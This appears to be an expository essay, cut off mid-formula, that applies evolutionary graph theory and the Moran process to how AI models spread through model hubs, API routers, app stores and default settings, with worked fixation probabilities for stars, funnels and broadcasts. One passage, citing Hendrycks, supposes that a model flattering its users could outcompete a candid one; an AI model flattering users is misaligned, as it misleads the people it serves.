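# Model hubs, app stores and API routers as replacement graphs for AI models

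## Treating AI models as a population that is copied and replaced

Evolutionary graph theory, a branch of mathematical biology, studies populations in which each individual can replace only certain others. Its central result is that who can replace whom changes the odds that a new type will spread through the whole population. Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak introduced the theory in 2005, in *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs*. They focused mainly on organisms and cells, but also applied the theory to human organisations. For example, if ideas flow only downward from a chief executive, only the chief executive's ideas can prevail.

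AI models are a newer candidate for the same treatment. Companies release them, other developers copy and alter them, and app developers often switch from one to another within months. Much of this happens through a few platforms, whose design may affect which models can replace which. Applying the theory requires deciding what counts as an individual, what counts as a copy, and what the copy replaces.

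### Hubs, routers and stores

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. A model version is one fixed set of weights, released on a given date under a given name. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) use this definition in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, a study of how fast versions lose their market. They point out that after a developer releases a successor under the same family name, the old version usually stays on sale with its weights unchanged. A version therefore does not wear out, and it loses its market only because something else has become more attractive.

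A model hub is a site that hosts model weights for download. The largest is Hugging Face, which *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes as the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. It now holds more than 3 million public models and 1.5 million small hosted apps, according to *Hugging Face报告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news story on the hub's own autumn figures.

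The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026 as part of its Qwen family. On the hub route, Alibaba uploads the weights, and anyone with a strong enough computer can download and run them. Often there are volunteers between Alibaba and the user, who compress the weights to fit on a smaller machine (quantizing) or train them further on special material (fine-tuning), then upload the result as a new model. The hub lists 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and Alibaba's own team published 54 of them. Both counts come from The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short digest of the hub's mid-year report.

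People can also use the same weights without downloading them. An API lets one program send requests to another, and an API router gives access to many models through a single API. OpenRouter is the best-documented example. Because Qwen's weights are public, several hosting companies can load them and sell access. An app developer writes the model's name into a request, and OpenRouter forwards the request to one of the hosts and returns the answer. To try a rival model, the developer changes one string of text, as Zhang and colleagues note, and pays the posted price plus a small fee. OpenRouter also offers models whose weights are secret, but only the model's developer and its partners can host them. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the router handled 250 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the last full week of November 2026.

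App stores such as Apple's App Store and Google Play are one step further from the model because they list finished apps. Suppose a software firm builds a language tutor on Qwen. The store lists and ranks the tutor, and a student who installs it may never learn which model writes the replies. The firm can usually replace Qwen with another model on its own servers without changing the listing. The store's listings and rankings therefore affect which models are used only through the apps built on them. OpenRouter also keeps a directory of apps, and its front page lists the number of apps using the router as more than 250,000. The choice of app is furthest removed from the choice of model in the AI companies' chat products. These companies usually switch the default model on the day of a release, so everyone on the default changes model without choosing to.

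### Lewontin's conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and those rates are heritable, so the offspring of prolific parents tend to be prolific. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats it as a generally accepted summary, but notes that some philosophers challenge its generality, mostly over the role of chance. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied the three conditions to AI, calling them variation, retention and differential fitness.

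Variation is easy to find. Two models could both run the language tutor but differ in price, accuracy, or how readily they flatter the student. Distinguishable models that could fill the same role are called variants.

Whether AI models meet the condition of heredity depends on how it is defined. A fine-tuned Qwen starts from its parent's weights and keeps much of its parent's behaviour. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed the records of 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found that models of the same family resemble one another more than random pairs do. It measured resemblance in descriptive data such as licences, languages and task labels, so the result shows that traits pass down. Lewontin's principle has a stricter requirement, that the success of parents and offspring be correlated. Hendrycks uses a looser definition that counts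 any similarity between one generation and the next, including similarity that comes from developers reusing datasets and designs when they train a model from scratch.

The hub's counts of derivative models measure differential propagation. By the summer of 2026, developers had built 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, 2.6 times as many as for Meta's, according to hub figures that Constellation Research quotes.

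Lewontin's scheme is easy to apply beyond biology because it specifies no mechanism of inheritance and does not require scarcity. Lewontin expressly allowed for cultural transmission, and two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The market for AI models has looked much like this. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that weekly use of the four leading labs' closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, while their share of all traffic fell from 64% to 23% because use of rival models grew faster.

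Researchers disagree about how much selection, as opposed to deliberate design, explains what AI models are like. Even if all three conditions hold, they imply only that a population will change. Calculating the probability that a better variant takes over requires a quantitative model.

### The Moran process

The statistician Patrick Moran published the standard model in 1958. It has a population of fixed size N and repeats one cycle:

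1. Choose one individual to copy, with a probability proportional to its fitness.
2. Choose one individual to remove, each with the same probability 1/N.
3. Put the copy in the vacant place.

The cycle runs until every individual is of one type. Suppose there are 100 apps that each run one model, with 99 running the resident model and one running a newcomer. The newcomer's relative fitness, r, is the rate at which others copy it, with the resident's rate set to 1. If r is 1.1, the app with the newcomer is 10% more likely to be copied than any other app. Fixation means that the newcomer ends up in all 100 apps, and the fixation probability is the chance that this happens starting from one copy.

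The formula follows from one cancellation. When the newcomer holds i places, its count rises in a given cycle with probability

[ri / (ri + N − i)] × [(N − i) / N]

and falls with probability

[(N − i) / (ri + N − i)] × [i / N].

Divide the second expression by the first and everything drops out except 1/r. However common or rare the newcomer is, its count is r times as likely to rise as to fall. Write ρᵢ for its chance of fixation when it holds i places. Each further place then adds 1/r times as much to that chance as the place before it: ρᵢ₊₁ − ρᵢ = (1/r)(ρᵢ − ρᵢ₋₁). The additions must sum to 1 by the time the newcomer holds all N places, so ρ₁ × (1 + 1/r + … + 1/rᴺ⁻¹) = 1. Summing the series gives

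ρ₁ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ).

With N = 100 and r = 1.1, the numerator is 0.0909 and the denominator is almost exactly 1, so a newcomer with a 10% advantage takes over only about 9.1% of the time. Much of the risk comes at the first change in its count, which eliminates it 48% of the time. At r = 1 the fraction becomes 0/0, but its limit is 1/N, or 1%, because 100 equal competitors have equal chances. At r = 0.9 the probability is about 3 in a million. A 10% handicap therefore reduces the neutral chance by a factor of more than 3,000, while a 10% advantage raises it only about ninefold.

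Chance matters more in a small population. With ten apps instead of a hundred, the newcomer with r = 0.9 takes over 5.9% of the time and the one with r = 1.1 only 14.8%. If ten large buyers in effect choose the models for everyone else, the calculation for ten applies, however many people use the apps.

The formula makes two simplifications that matter for AI. It follows one newcomer at a time, whereas OpenRouter added about 1.8 models a day in 2026. It also holds r constant. The textbook chapter *Moran Process* works through an example in which r changes. In a reading group of four, one student starts citing a new preprint instead of the usual textbook, and each source is worth more to a student when others cite it too. The preprint takes over with probability 2/9, slightly below the 1/4 expected from chance alone. The same may well be true of AI models, since people build more tools and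 write more advice for popular ones.

Relative fitness also measures only how much a model spreads, whatever the cause. Hendrycks observes that a product that only appears useful can win adopters just as a useful one does, so a model that flatters its users could have an r above 1 while a more candid model has an r below 1.

In Moran's version, any individual can replace any other. Lieberman and colleagues instead place individuals at the nodes of a network, called a replacement graph, and give each arrow a weight, the probability that a copy made at one node replaces the individual at another. On such a graph, it also matters whether copying or removal comes first. An amplifier of selection is a graph that raises the fixation probability of advantageous variants and lowers that of disadvantageous ones, compared with the fully mixed population. A suppressor does the reverse. For the 100 apps,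 an amplifier would raise the advantageous newcomer's 9.1% chance of fixation and lower the disadvantageous newcomer's 3 in a million, while the most extreme suppressor would give all three newcomers the same 1% chance. Amplification helps spread whatever trait drives r, so whether it is welcome depends on why users copy a model, such as for its accuracy or its flattery.

### What to count

All of this presupposes a population, and AI distribution offers at least three.

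The family tree records which models were made from which others, and it shows copying more clearly than any other source. Laufer and colleagues trace the descendants of granite-3.1, a language model from IBM. Its tree has 147 members across five generations. The base model has eighteen direct offspring, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen have offspring of their own. Uploading a derivative deletes no existing model, so the tree can only grow, and it has no counterpart to the last two steps of the Moran cycle. Researchers can measure what fraction of new models descend from Qwen, but a Qwen model cannot take the place of an IBM model in IBM's tree.

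Deployments come closer to fitting the mathematics. A deployment is one app, product or user account that runs a chosen model and could run another. When its owner switches, one model replaces another. Treating each deployment as holding a single model is roughly right for most apps on OpenRouter. In data running to April 2026, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month, and that the median application sent all its tokens to one. For the remaining third, the assumption is wrong, or at least too simple. The number of deployments also keeps rising, whereas N is fixed in Moran's model, and counting deployments gives a hobby project the same weight as a coding tool with a vast number of users.

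Platforms mostly publish shares of tokens, downloads or revenue, which correct for size. But shares always add up to 100%, so one model's gain always appears as a loss for others, and a model's share can fall much faster than its revenue. Zhang and colleagues find that a frontier version on OpenRouter loses 96% of its revenue share in its first year. Yet the median frontier version still on sale after a year earns only 8% less than before (39% less on another definition of the frontier), because the market has grown about twelvefold.

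Which model leads depends on which population is counted. Qwen leads by derivatives, with more than 170,000 in late November 2026 on the hub's count as 凤凰网 reports it. Alibaba had already given Fortune (2026) a figure above 300,000 in August, so the total apparently also depends on how a derivative is defined. The most downloaded single model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small program that turns sentences into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It accounted for 9.1% of downloads among the hub's top 3,000 models in the July 2026 snapshot that Friedman analyses in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. It could not do a chatbot's job, so it is hardly a variant of Qwen. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 led by tokens on OpenRouter in early December with 77.8 trillion in a week, six times the runner-up, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Closed models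 lead by spending. They accounted for nearly three quarters of the spending on OpenRouter in the week of November 23, although open-weight models handled 78% of the tokens.

A single event can also affect the family tree, deployments and token shares differently. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Qwen, uploads the result, and installs it in an app that used to run Meta's Llama. The family tree gains a model and loses none, but in that app a descendant of Qwen has replaced Llama. The change in token shares depends on the app's traffic, which may be negligible. Having the most descendants is therefore weak evidence that a family displaces its rivals, and a falling token share does not by itself show that any user left.

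Whether evolutionary graph theory describes AI distribution depends on three questions, each of which needs an answer for a stated population. The first is what shape the replacement graph has. It could be a star, where the centre and the leaves can replace each other but leaves never replace other leaves. It could be a funnel, whose layers narrow to one node that feeds back into the widest layer. Or it could be a one-way broadcast from a source that nothing can replace. The second question is whether new releases displace older models or fill places left empty when a provider retires a model. The third is whether the concentration of AI use on a few platforms strengthens or weakens selection for traits such as engagement and safety.

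## What stars, funnels and one-way broadcasts do to selection

Lieberman and colleagues kept Moran's cycle of copying and removal and changed only where a copy can land. After an individual is picked to reproduce, its copy follows one of the arrows leaving its node, chosen with probability proportional to the arrow's weight, and replaces the individual at the other end. Biologists call this order, with reproduction before removal, birth-death updating. A star that strengthens selection under this order weakens it if removal comes first.

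Many graphs do not change the odds at all. Suppose the newcomer holds some set of nodes. As the *Supplementary Notes* to the 2005 paper show, the number of nodes it holds is more likely to rise than to fall by a factor of

r × (total weight of the arrows leaving the set) / (total weight of the arrows entering it).

A circulation is a graph in which every node sends out as much weight as it takes in. The two totals then cancel for every possible set, so the factor is r and the newcomer's chance is the same as in the mixed population. A ring is a circulation, so a newcomer with r = 1.1 takes over a ring of 100 apps 9.1% of the time, even though each app can overwrite only its neighbours. Lieberman and colleagues proved that only circulations give the newcomer the same chance as the mixed population. A graph can therefore affect selection only if some nodes send out more weight than they take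 in.

### One-way broadcasts

Suppose that one of the 100 apps, the root, can overwrite the other 99 and that nothing can overwrite the root. A newcomer that starts in any other app will disappear, because the root's model eventually replaces it. A newcomer that starts at the root stays there and eventually fills every app. Its chance of starting at the root is 1 in 100, so a model takes over 1% of the time whether its fitness r is 1.1 or 0.9. Fitness affects only how long the takeover takes.

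Lieberman and colleagues proved that every variant has a 1/N chance of taking over a graph exactly when the graph has one root. The arrangement of the other nodes makes no difference. In a line of 100 apps where each can overwrite only the app to its right, the leftmost app's variant always takes over, even though 98 other apps also pass on copies.

With a second root, no newcomer can take over, so the fixation probability is zero at any relative fitness r. A newcomer in one root can never die out, but it can never enter the other root. Apps that receive copies from both roots keep switching between the two models indefinitely.

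A small group can have nearly the same effect as a single root. Suppose ten apps overwrite one another freely and also feed the other 90, which send nothing back. To take over, a newcomer must start among the ten, which happens 10% of the time, and then win there as it would in any mixed population of ten (14.8% of the time at r = 1.1 and 5.9% at r = 0.9). Its overall chances are therefore about 1.5% and 0.6%, compared with 1% for a neutral newcomer. Even among the ten, luck matters a great deal because the population is so small.

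Adlam, Chatterjee and Nowak (2015), in *Amplifiers of selection*, measure such distortions by the fitness a newcomer would need to have the same chance of taking over a large mixed population. If half of a large population is upstream and half downstream, a newcomer with fitness r has an equivalent fitness of 2r/(r + 1), so a 10% advantage works like one of 4.8%.

### The star

In a star of 100 apps, one app is the centre and 99 are leaves. A leaf that reproduces always overwrites the centre, which is its only neighbour. When the centre reproduces, it overwrites one of the leaves at random.

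The centre changes model or receives a fresh copy of the same one in almost every cycle, because almost every app that reproduces is a leaf. A given leaf receives a copy only about once in 10,000 cycles, since the centre must reproduce (about 1 chance in 100) and must then hit that leaf (1 in 99). The centre's occupant is therefore close to a fresh draw from the leaves each time, weighted by fitness. If i of the n leaves hold the newcomer, the centre holds it for a fraction ri/(ri + n − i) of the time. With F for the total fitness of the population, the number of leaves with the newcomer rises in a given cycle with probability

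[ri / (ri + n − i)] × (r/F) × [(n − i)/n]

and falls with probability

[(n − i) / (ri + n − i)] × (1/F) × [i/n].

Dividing the first by the second gives r², because the newcomer's fitness counts once when the leaves compete to fill the centre and again when the centre reproduces. On a large star, a model with a 10% advantage therefore does as well as one with a 21% advantage would in a mixed population.

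The r² rule is an approximation for large stars. Chalub's *Asymptotic expression for the fixation probability of a mutant in star graphs* (2014) corrects the formula that Lieberman and colleagues gave for it. Broom and Rychtář's *An analysis of the fixation probability of a mutant on special classes* (2008) gives the exact probabilities for a star of any size. A newcomer that starts in a leaf takes over with probability [nr/(nr + 1)]/S, and one that starts at the centre does so with probability [r/(n + r)]/S, where S = 1 + [n/(n + r)] × (q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹) and q = (n + r)/(r(nr + 1)).

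On a star with 99 leaves and r = 1.1, a newcomer has a 17.2% chance of taking over if it starts at a leaf and a 0.19% chance if it starts at the centre. The average over all 100 starting places is 17.0%, close to the 17.4% that the r² rule predicts. The table compares this average with the results for the other structures, also for newcomers equally likely to start anywhere.

| Structure, N = 100 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
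|---|---|---|---|
| Fully mixed population | 3 in a million | 1% | 9.1% |
| Star | 2.5 in 10 billion | 1% | 17.0% |
| Ten upstream, 90 downstream | 0.6% | 1% | 1.5% |
| One root | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two or more roots | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The star and the one-rooted graph differ most in their effect on a model with a handicap. If a flaw makes apps copy a model 10% less often, the model's chance of takeover is about 12,000 times lower on the star than in the mixed population, but more than 3,000 times higher on the one-rooted graph. The chance is higher on the one-rooted graph because the other 99 apps can't displace a model once it is at the root.

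### Why the leaves must be able to replace the centre

An ordinary star and a one-way broadcast both have a central node linked to all the others, but only the star also has arrows pointing back to the centre. In a star with 99 leaves, each leaf sends all its copies to the centre, while the centre divides its copies among the leaves. The inward arrow on each link therefore has 99 times the weight of the outward one.

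Marrec, Lamberti and Bitbol (2020), in *Toward a universal model for spatially structured populations*, let this ratio vary. They modelled microbes that live in separate groups, one at each node, and rarely move between them. A star amplifies selection only when more flows along each link towards the centre than away from it. At a ratio of 99, their formula reproduces the 17.0% chance of taking over for a newcomer with r = 1.1 on 100 nodes. If the two arrows are equally heavy, the star is a circulation and the chance is 9.1%. With an inward arrow one tenth as heavy as the outward one, the chance drops to 2.2%, and as the inward arrows vanish it approaches the 1% of the one-rooted graph.

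Even a strong inward flow may not be enough to amplify selection. In *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations*, Abbara and Bitbol (2023) studied groups that exchange members often. In their model, which is based on laboratory experiments, each group grows for a while, and then random samples transferred within and between groups start the next round. They proved that, under these conditions, no graph gives newcomers with a small advantage a better chance of taking over than a mixed population does. Circulations give them the same chance, and all other graphs give them a lower one, including stars with a heavy inward flow. Newcomers do better than in a mixed population if they start in a group that sends out more than it receives, but on average this gain is smaller than the loss for those that start elsewhere. Abbara and Bitbol found amplification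 only where exchange was rare and the advantage very small.

This result would apply to AI models if the nodes were companies that each run several models and often borrow from one another. It would matter less if each node were a single app with a single model. What we count as a node can therefore reverse the prediction for the same star.

### Where new variants start

The star's 17.0% also depends on newcomers being equally likely to start at any node, so 99 in 100 start in a leaf. This assumption, called uniform initialization, suits variants that appear independently of copying, such as a model that an app's developer trains from scratch.

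Other variants arise during copying, for example when a developer fine-tunes a model while installing it. They appear most often where copies land most often, which in a star is the centre. Theorists call this temperature initialization, because they call a node hot if copies often overwrite it. The centre is a bad place to start because a newcomer there must reproduce before any of the 99 leaves does, and at r = 1.1 its chance of doing so is about 1.1%.

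On the star of 100 apps, 99% of variants that arise in copying start at the centre. When the exact chances are weighted by starting position, a newcomer with r = 1.1 has a 0.36% chance of taking over, compared with 9.1% in the mixed population. Adlam and colleagues proved that this chance falls to zero as the star grows, and they classify the star as a suppressor for variants that arise this way.

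The star makes takeover harder for every newcomer, including neutral ones. On the star, a neutral variant that arises in copying has only a 0.02% chance of taking over. An advantageous one is about 18 times as likely to do so, compared with nine times in the mixed population. *Fixation probabilities in graph-structured populations under weak selection* therefore describes the star as an absolute suppressor but a relative amplifier when variants arise in copying.

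*Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* (Sharma, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding about populations that face new mutations over a long time. Stars whose mutants arise in copying reached a higher average fitness than mixed populations, and did as well as stars whose mutants start anywhere. Good mutants seldom took over these stars, but nearly all the bad ones failed too, which made up for the loss.

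A small change to the arrows can restore the star's power to amplify. Adlam and colleagues gave every node an arrow to itself, so that many copies replace their own parent. With the right weights, the centre no longer receives most of the new variants, and the r² rule holds wherever they arise. Pavlogiannis, Tkadlec and colleagues (2018), in *Construction of arbitrarily strong amplifiers of natural selection using evolutionary graph theory*, proved that almost any connected graph can amplify selection as strongly as one likes, given arrows from nodes to themselves and suitable weights. They choose a small hub and set the weights so that copies on the surrounding branches spread mainly towards it. A better new variant spreads down its branch, enters the hub repeatedly until it fills it, and then spreads out to the other branches.

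Whether selection is stronger or weaker on an AI platform therefore depends on how often each kind of replacement happens (the weights) and where new models first appear, as well as on who is connected to whom.

### Funnels and superstars

In the funnel of evolutionary graph theory, each layer of nodes sends its copies to a narrower one, and the single node at the end sends its copies back to the widest layer. Lieberman and colleagues reported that in a large funnel with k layers, a newcomer with relative fitness r behaves as if its fitness were r to the power k. They reasoned that each layer gives selection another chance to act before a copy returns to the widest layer.

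A funnel in the everyday sense has no arrows from its narrow end back to its wide end. If many small developers propose models, reviewers forward a few and a single product adopts one, the small developers can influence the product, but nothing in the diagram can replace their models. In the theory's terms, each small developer is a root, and no newcomer can take over a graph with more than one root. If the arrows instead run from the product out to ever larger groups of users, the graph has one root, and fitness has no effect on a newcomer's odds of taking over. The funnel amplifies selection only when it also has arrows from the narrow end back to the wide end.

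Lieberman and colleagues proposed a second structure, the superstar, and sketched a proof for it. Each of its leaves contains a large reservoir of nodes that all feed into a one-way chain. The chains lead to a shared centre, which sends copies back to all the reservoirs. With k − 2 nodes in each chain, a newcomer's chance of taking over was supposed to approach 1 − 1/rᵏ as the graph grew.

Díaz, Goldberg and colleagues (2012) proved in *On the fixation probability of superstars* that this formula is wrong for k = 5. They calculated the chance that a newcomer in one reservoir ever reaches the centre and reproduces there, which it must do to take over. The chance of takeover is therefore at most 1 − (r + 1)/(2r⁵ + r + 1) in the limit of large graphs. At r = 2 this upper bound is 95.5%, below the 96.9% given by the original formula. They also simulated superstars of roughly 40,000 nodes. For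 r = 1.1 and k = 12, newcomers took over in 42% of simulations, compared with the 68% the formula predicts.

The error came from treating neighbouring nodes in a chain as independent. Hauert, one of the 2005 paper's three authors, helped correct it in *Fixation probabilities on superstars, revisited and revised* (Jamieson-Lane and Hauert, 2015). That paper points out that newcomers move down a chain in clusters, called trains. A newcomer that reproduces within a train usually overwrites another newcomer, often its own offspring, and gains nothing. The problem appears only when k is 5 or more, and the original simulations covered only k = 3 and k = 4.

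The correction weakens the superstar, but it still amplifies selection. For a long chain of H nodes, the chance of takeover is roughly 1 − 1/(r⁴H), so lengthening the chain helps far less than the original formula implied. With r = 2 and H = 50, a newcomer on a very large superstar still takes over about 99.5% of the time, compared with 50% in a mixed population. Jamieson-Lane and Hauert found that nearly all the amplification disappears if fitness affects how long an individual survives instead of how often it reproduces. They also found that if new variants arise during copying, they mostly start at the top of a chain and die out.

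The evidence for the funnel is thinner, because the number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of layers and simulation soon becomes impractical. Díaz and colleagues cite simulations by Barbosa and colleagues in which three-layer funnels of up to about 1,600 nodes came close to the original formula. Random layered graphs, which Barbosa and colleagues thought more realistic, generally did better than the mixed population but much worse than the formula. Even if an AI platform had layers and feedback, it would be unwise to expect the ideal funnel's full effect.

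### Nodes and arrows on AI platforms

A node in a replacement graph must hold one variant at a time. A hub's catalogue, OpenRouter's model list and an app store's listings don't qualify as nodes, because adding an entry removes none of the others. So none of them is the centre of a star, even though everyone passes through them.

The places in the graph that hold one model each are mostly deployments. If developers choose models by watching what other developers run, and the platform only supplies the information and the weights, any deployment can influence any other. The replacement graph is then close to a fully mixed population, even if the platform looks central on a diagram, so heavy traffic through one hub or router is not evidence that the graph is a star.

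Default settings are better candidates for a central node. According to Hugging Face's documentation, its Transformers library, which developers use to run downloaded models, loads a default model when a program specifies a task, such as speech recognition, without naming a model. *Default models for pipeline tasks*, a thread on the company's forum, traces these defaults to a list in the library's source code. Only the library's maintainers can change that list for everyone. When they change a default, the new model can replace the old one in every program that doesn't name a model, once the program's owner updates the library. Those programs can't change the default in return, so each task's default is the root of a separate one-way broadcast. The reach of these broadcasts is probably limited, since the library warns developers not to rely on the defaults in production.

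The default model in an AI company's chat product has the same shape and a far larger audience. The 1/N result does not apply directly, because it assumes that newcomers are equally likely to start anywhere. A company puts its new version at the root, so the version reaches every account on the default with near certainty. As in the theory, the outcome does not depend on r, because all these users receive the new model no matter how readily they would have copied it from one another.

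Users' preferences can still matter in two ways. A company may study them before choosing its next default, which adds an inward arrow to the graph, though its effect depends on the company's judgement. Users can also switch to a rival. Each company has its own root, and its releases cannot overwrite another company's default. As in the graph with several roots, no single model takes over everything, and the accounts that move between companies resemble the downstream nodes that keep switching.

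A default could act as the centre of an amplifying star only if deployments overwrote it much more often than it overwrote them. If each of the 100 apps in the star reproduced about once a day, the centre would receive about 99 copies a day, while each leaf would receive about one every 99 days. A chat product's default does the opposite, staying the same between releases and then changing all its followers at once.

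In an app store, the node is the app developer's model setting rather than the listing, which adds a layer. When the maker of the language tutor replaces Qwen, all the tutor's users change model too. A few developers of popular apps therefore form a small upstream group that supplies models to a large downstream one. New models enter through the upstream group, when a developer tries them, so for ten such developers who copy one another freely, the relevant chances are the 14.8% and 5.9% of a mixed population of ten. The 1.5% and 0.6% would apply only if most new models started with users who could not pass them on. Users also change models when they switch tutors, but a phone can hold several tutors at once, so it is not a clean node.

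On a router, the natural node is the model name that a developer writes into an app's requests. OpenRouter lets developers list several models there, and it tries the next one if the first fails because of downtime, a rate limit or a moderation filter. The second model answers that request without taking the first one's place, so a fallback is not a replacement in Moran's sense.

The Auto Router comes closest to a star. A developer who enters "openrouter/auto" instead of a model's name leaves the choice to the service. In 2025, OpenRouter's *Model Routing* described using a tool from NotDiamond, another company, to pick a model for each prompt from a selected set. According to more recent OpenRouter documentation, the service now sorts the prompt by type of task and removes models that the developer's settings rule out. It then ranks the remaining models by their share of market spending,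 using the top one first and keeping others as fallbacks. This change created an inward arrow, because other customers' spending now helps determine which models the Auto Router's users get.

The Auto Router still differs from the star in the theory in two ways. First, the centre of a star adopts the model of whichever leaf reproduced last, so even a rare newcomer sometimes occupies it. A ranking by spending changes only when one model overtakes another, so a model with few customers may never reach the top. Second, the customers who influence the choice are mostly not the ones who receive it. Developers who name their own models shape the spending shares, but the Auto Router does not change their settings. Developers who use the Auto Router receive its choice. If their spending does not count towards the shares, they have no influence on that choice and are a downstream group attached to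 the population of developers who choose for themselves. If their spending does count, the leading model gains share simply because the Auto Router already favours it, and r rises with popularity instead of staying constant as the star's formula requires.

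## Why it matters whether a birth or a death comes first

The star's 17.0% is based on the assumption that a model loses its place only when a rival's copy overwrites it. But a provider can also stop serving a model version before any rival arrives, and then every app that runs it needs another one, even if nothing better exists. In death-birth updating, a model is removed first and then replaced, and under this order the star suppresses selection instead of amplifying it.

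### One star under two rules

Take a star of five apps, with one centre and four leaves. One leaf runs a newcomer with r = 1.1, and the other four apps run the resident model. Under birth-death updating, each cycle has two steps:

1. Choose an app to copy, with a probability proportional to its model's fitness. The newcomer's chance is 1.1 in 5.1, or 21.6%.
2. Overwrite a random neighbour of that app. From a leaf, the newcomer's copy always lands on the centre.

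The newcomer disappears only if the centre reproduces and its copy replaces the newcomer rather than one of the other three leaves, which happens 4.9% of the time. The newcomer is therefore 4.4 times as likely to gain a second place as to lose its only one.

Death-birth updating reverses the steps:

1. Choose an app to lose its model, each with probability 1/5.
2. Let the neighbours compete to fill the empty place, each with a probability proportional to its fitness.

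The newcomer's leaf now empties 20% of the time, and its only neighbour, the centre, refills it with the resident model. The newcomer spreads only if the centre empties and the newcomer then beats the three other leaves to fill it. The chance of both is 5.4%, so the newcomer is 3.7 times as likely to disappear as to spread.

When a death comes first on a star, fitness matters only if the centre empties, because the centre fills every empty leaf unopposed. On a star of 100 apps, 99 of every 100 removals empty a leaf, so fitness can affect only one replacement in 100. In a fully mixed population, all the other apps compete for every empty place.

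Allen, Sample and colleagues (2019), in *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating*, give the chance of takeover on a star under this rule as

[((N − 1)r + 1) / (N(r + 1))] × [1/N + r/(N + 2r − 2)].

The table compares the two rules for newcomers equally likely to start anywhere.

| | Birth-death, star | Birth-death, mixed | Death-birth, star | Death-birth, mixed |
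|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 apps, r = 1.1 | 25.3% | 24.0% | 21.2% | 22.9% |
| 100 apps, r = 1.1 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 1.1% | 9.0% |
| 100 apps, r = 0.9 | 2.5 in 10 billion | 3 in a million | 0.9% | 3 in a million |

The mixed population does slightly worse under death-birth updating because a model that has just lost its place cannot compete for it. The star changes far more. With 100 apps, good and bad newcomers have almost the same chance of taking over, about 1%, much as they do in a one-way broadcast. Where a newcomer starts now matters more than its fitness. A newcomer with r = 1.1 takes over 52% of the time from the centre and 0.6% of the time from a leaf, while one with r = 0.9 takes over 47% of the time from the centre.

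The ratio of inward to outward flow, which Marrec and colleagues used to describe stars, explains the reversal. On the star of 100 apps, this ratio is 99 under birth-death updating. Under death-birth updating it is 1/99, because every leaf takes all its replacements from the centre, while the centre draws its replacements equally from the 99 leaves.

### How common the reversal is

The reversal is also common among graphs less extreme than the star. Hindersin and Traulsen (2015), in *Most undirected random graphs are amplifiers of selection for Birth-death dynamics*, generated random graphs of up to 14 nodes by including each possible link with a fixed probability. For each connected graph, they calculated a newcomer's chance of takeover at five fitness values from 0.75 to 1.75 and compared it with the chance in a mixed population under the same rule.

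Hindersin and Traulsen found that almost every graph that differed from the mixed population was an amplifier under birth-death updating. Under death-birth updating, they found no amplifiers, and almost all the graphs were suppressors. A ring of four nodes was an exception, because it lowered the chances of both advantageous and disadvantageous newcomers taking over.

The study also tested 500 random graphs with one-way links, which are closer to AI platforms, where a default may send out many copies and receive none. Death-birth updating again produced no amplifiers, while birth-death updating produced some amplifiers and many suppressors. These graphs were small, and most random graphs differ only slightly from a mixed population, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

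Death-birth amplifiers exist, but they are rare and limited. Allen and colleagues found some among graphs with unequal weights. One example is the fan, a star whose leaves form small, tightly linked groups. Large fans can raise a slightly advantageous newcomer's chance of taking over by up to half, but they stop amplifying once r exceeds about 1.62.

Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2019) proved in *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating* that every death-birth amplifier, apart from weighted versions of the complete graph, fails in this way when r is large enough. This happens because fitness cannot protect a newcomer from losing its place. If every node has d neighbours, the newcomer's node empties before any neighbouring node does with probability 1/(d + 1), however fit the newcomer is.

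Some specially designed graphs amplify selection under both rules. Svoboda, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process*, joined a birth-death amplifier to a death-birth amplifier by one weak link. In a version with 1,001 nodes, a newcomer with r = 1.05 was at least 44% more likely to take over than in a mixed population under birth-death updating, and at least 14% more likely under death-birth updating. Most copies crossed the link in one direction under the first rule and in the opposite direction under the second, so a map of who can replace whom doesn't show which half is upstream unless the rule is also known.

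### A death rate that moves a star from one rule to the other

AI models probably lose places in both ways. Some developers leave a model for a better one, while others leave because the provider has switched it off. Dew and Overton (2025), in *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*, studied such mixtures with a continuous-time mathematical model that treats births and deaths as separate events.

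In the model, individuals reproduce at a rate equal to their fitness, which is 1 for residents and r for newcomers. Both types also die at the same intrinsic rate δ, which does not depend on competition. If a copy lands on an occupied node, it and the occupant each have an even chance of surviving. If a node is empty, its neighbours compete by fitness to fill it. These follow-up events happen so fast that each node effectively always has one occupant.

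Write fᵢ for the fitness of the individual at node i, and wᵢⱼ for the share of its copies that go to node j. It replaces the individual at j at the rate

½ fᵢwᵢⱼ + δ × fᵢwᵢⱼ / (sum of fₖwₖⱼ over the other nodes k that send copies to j).

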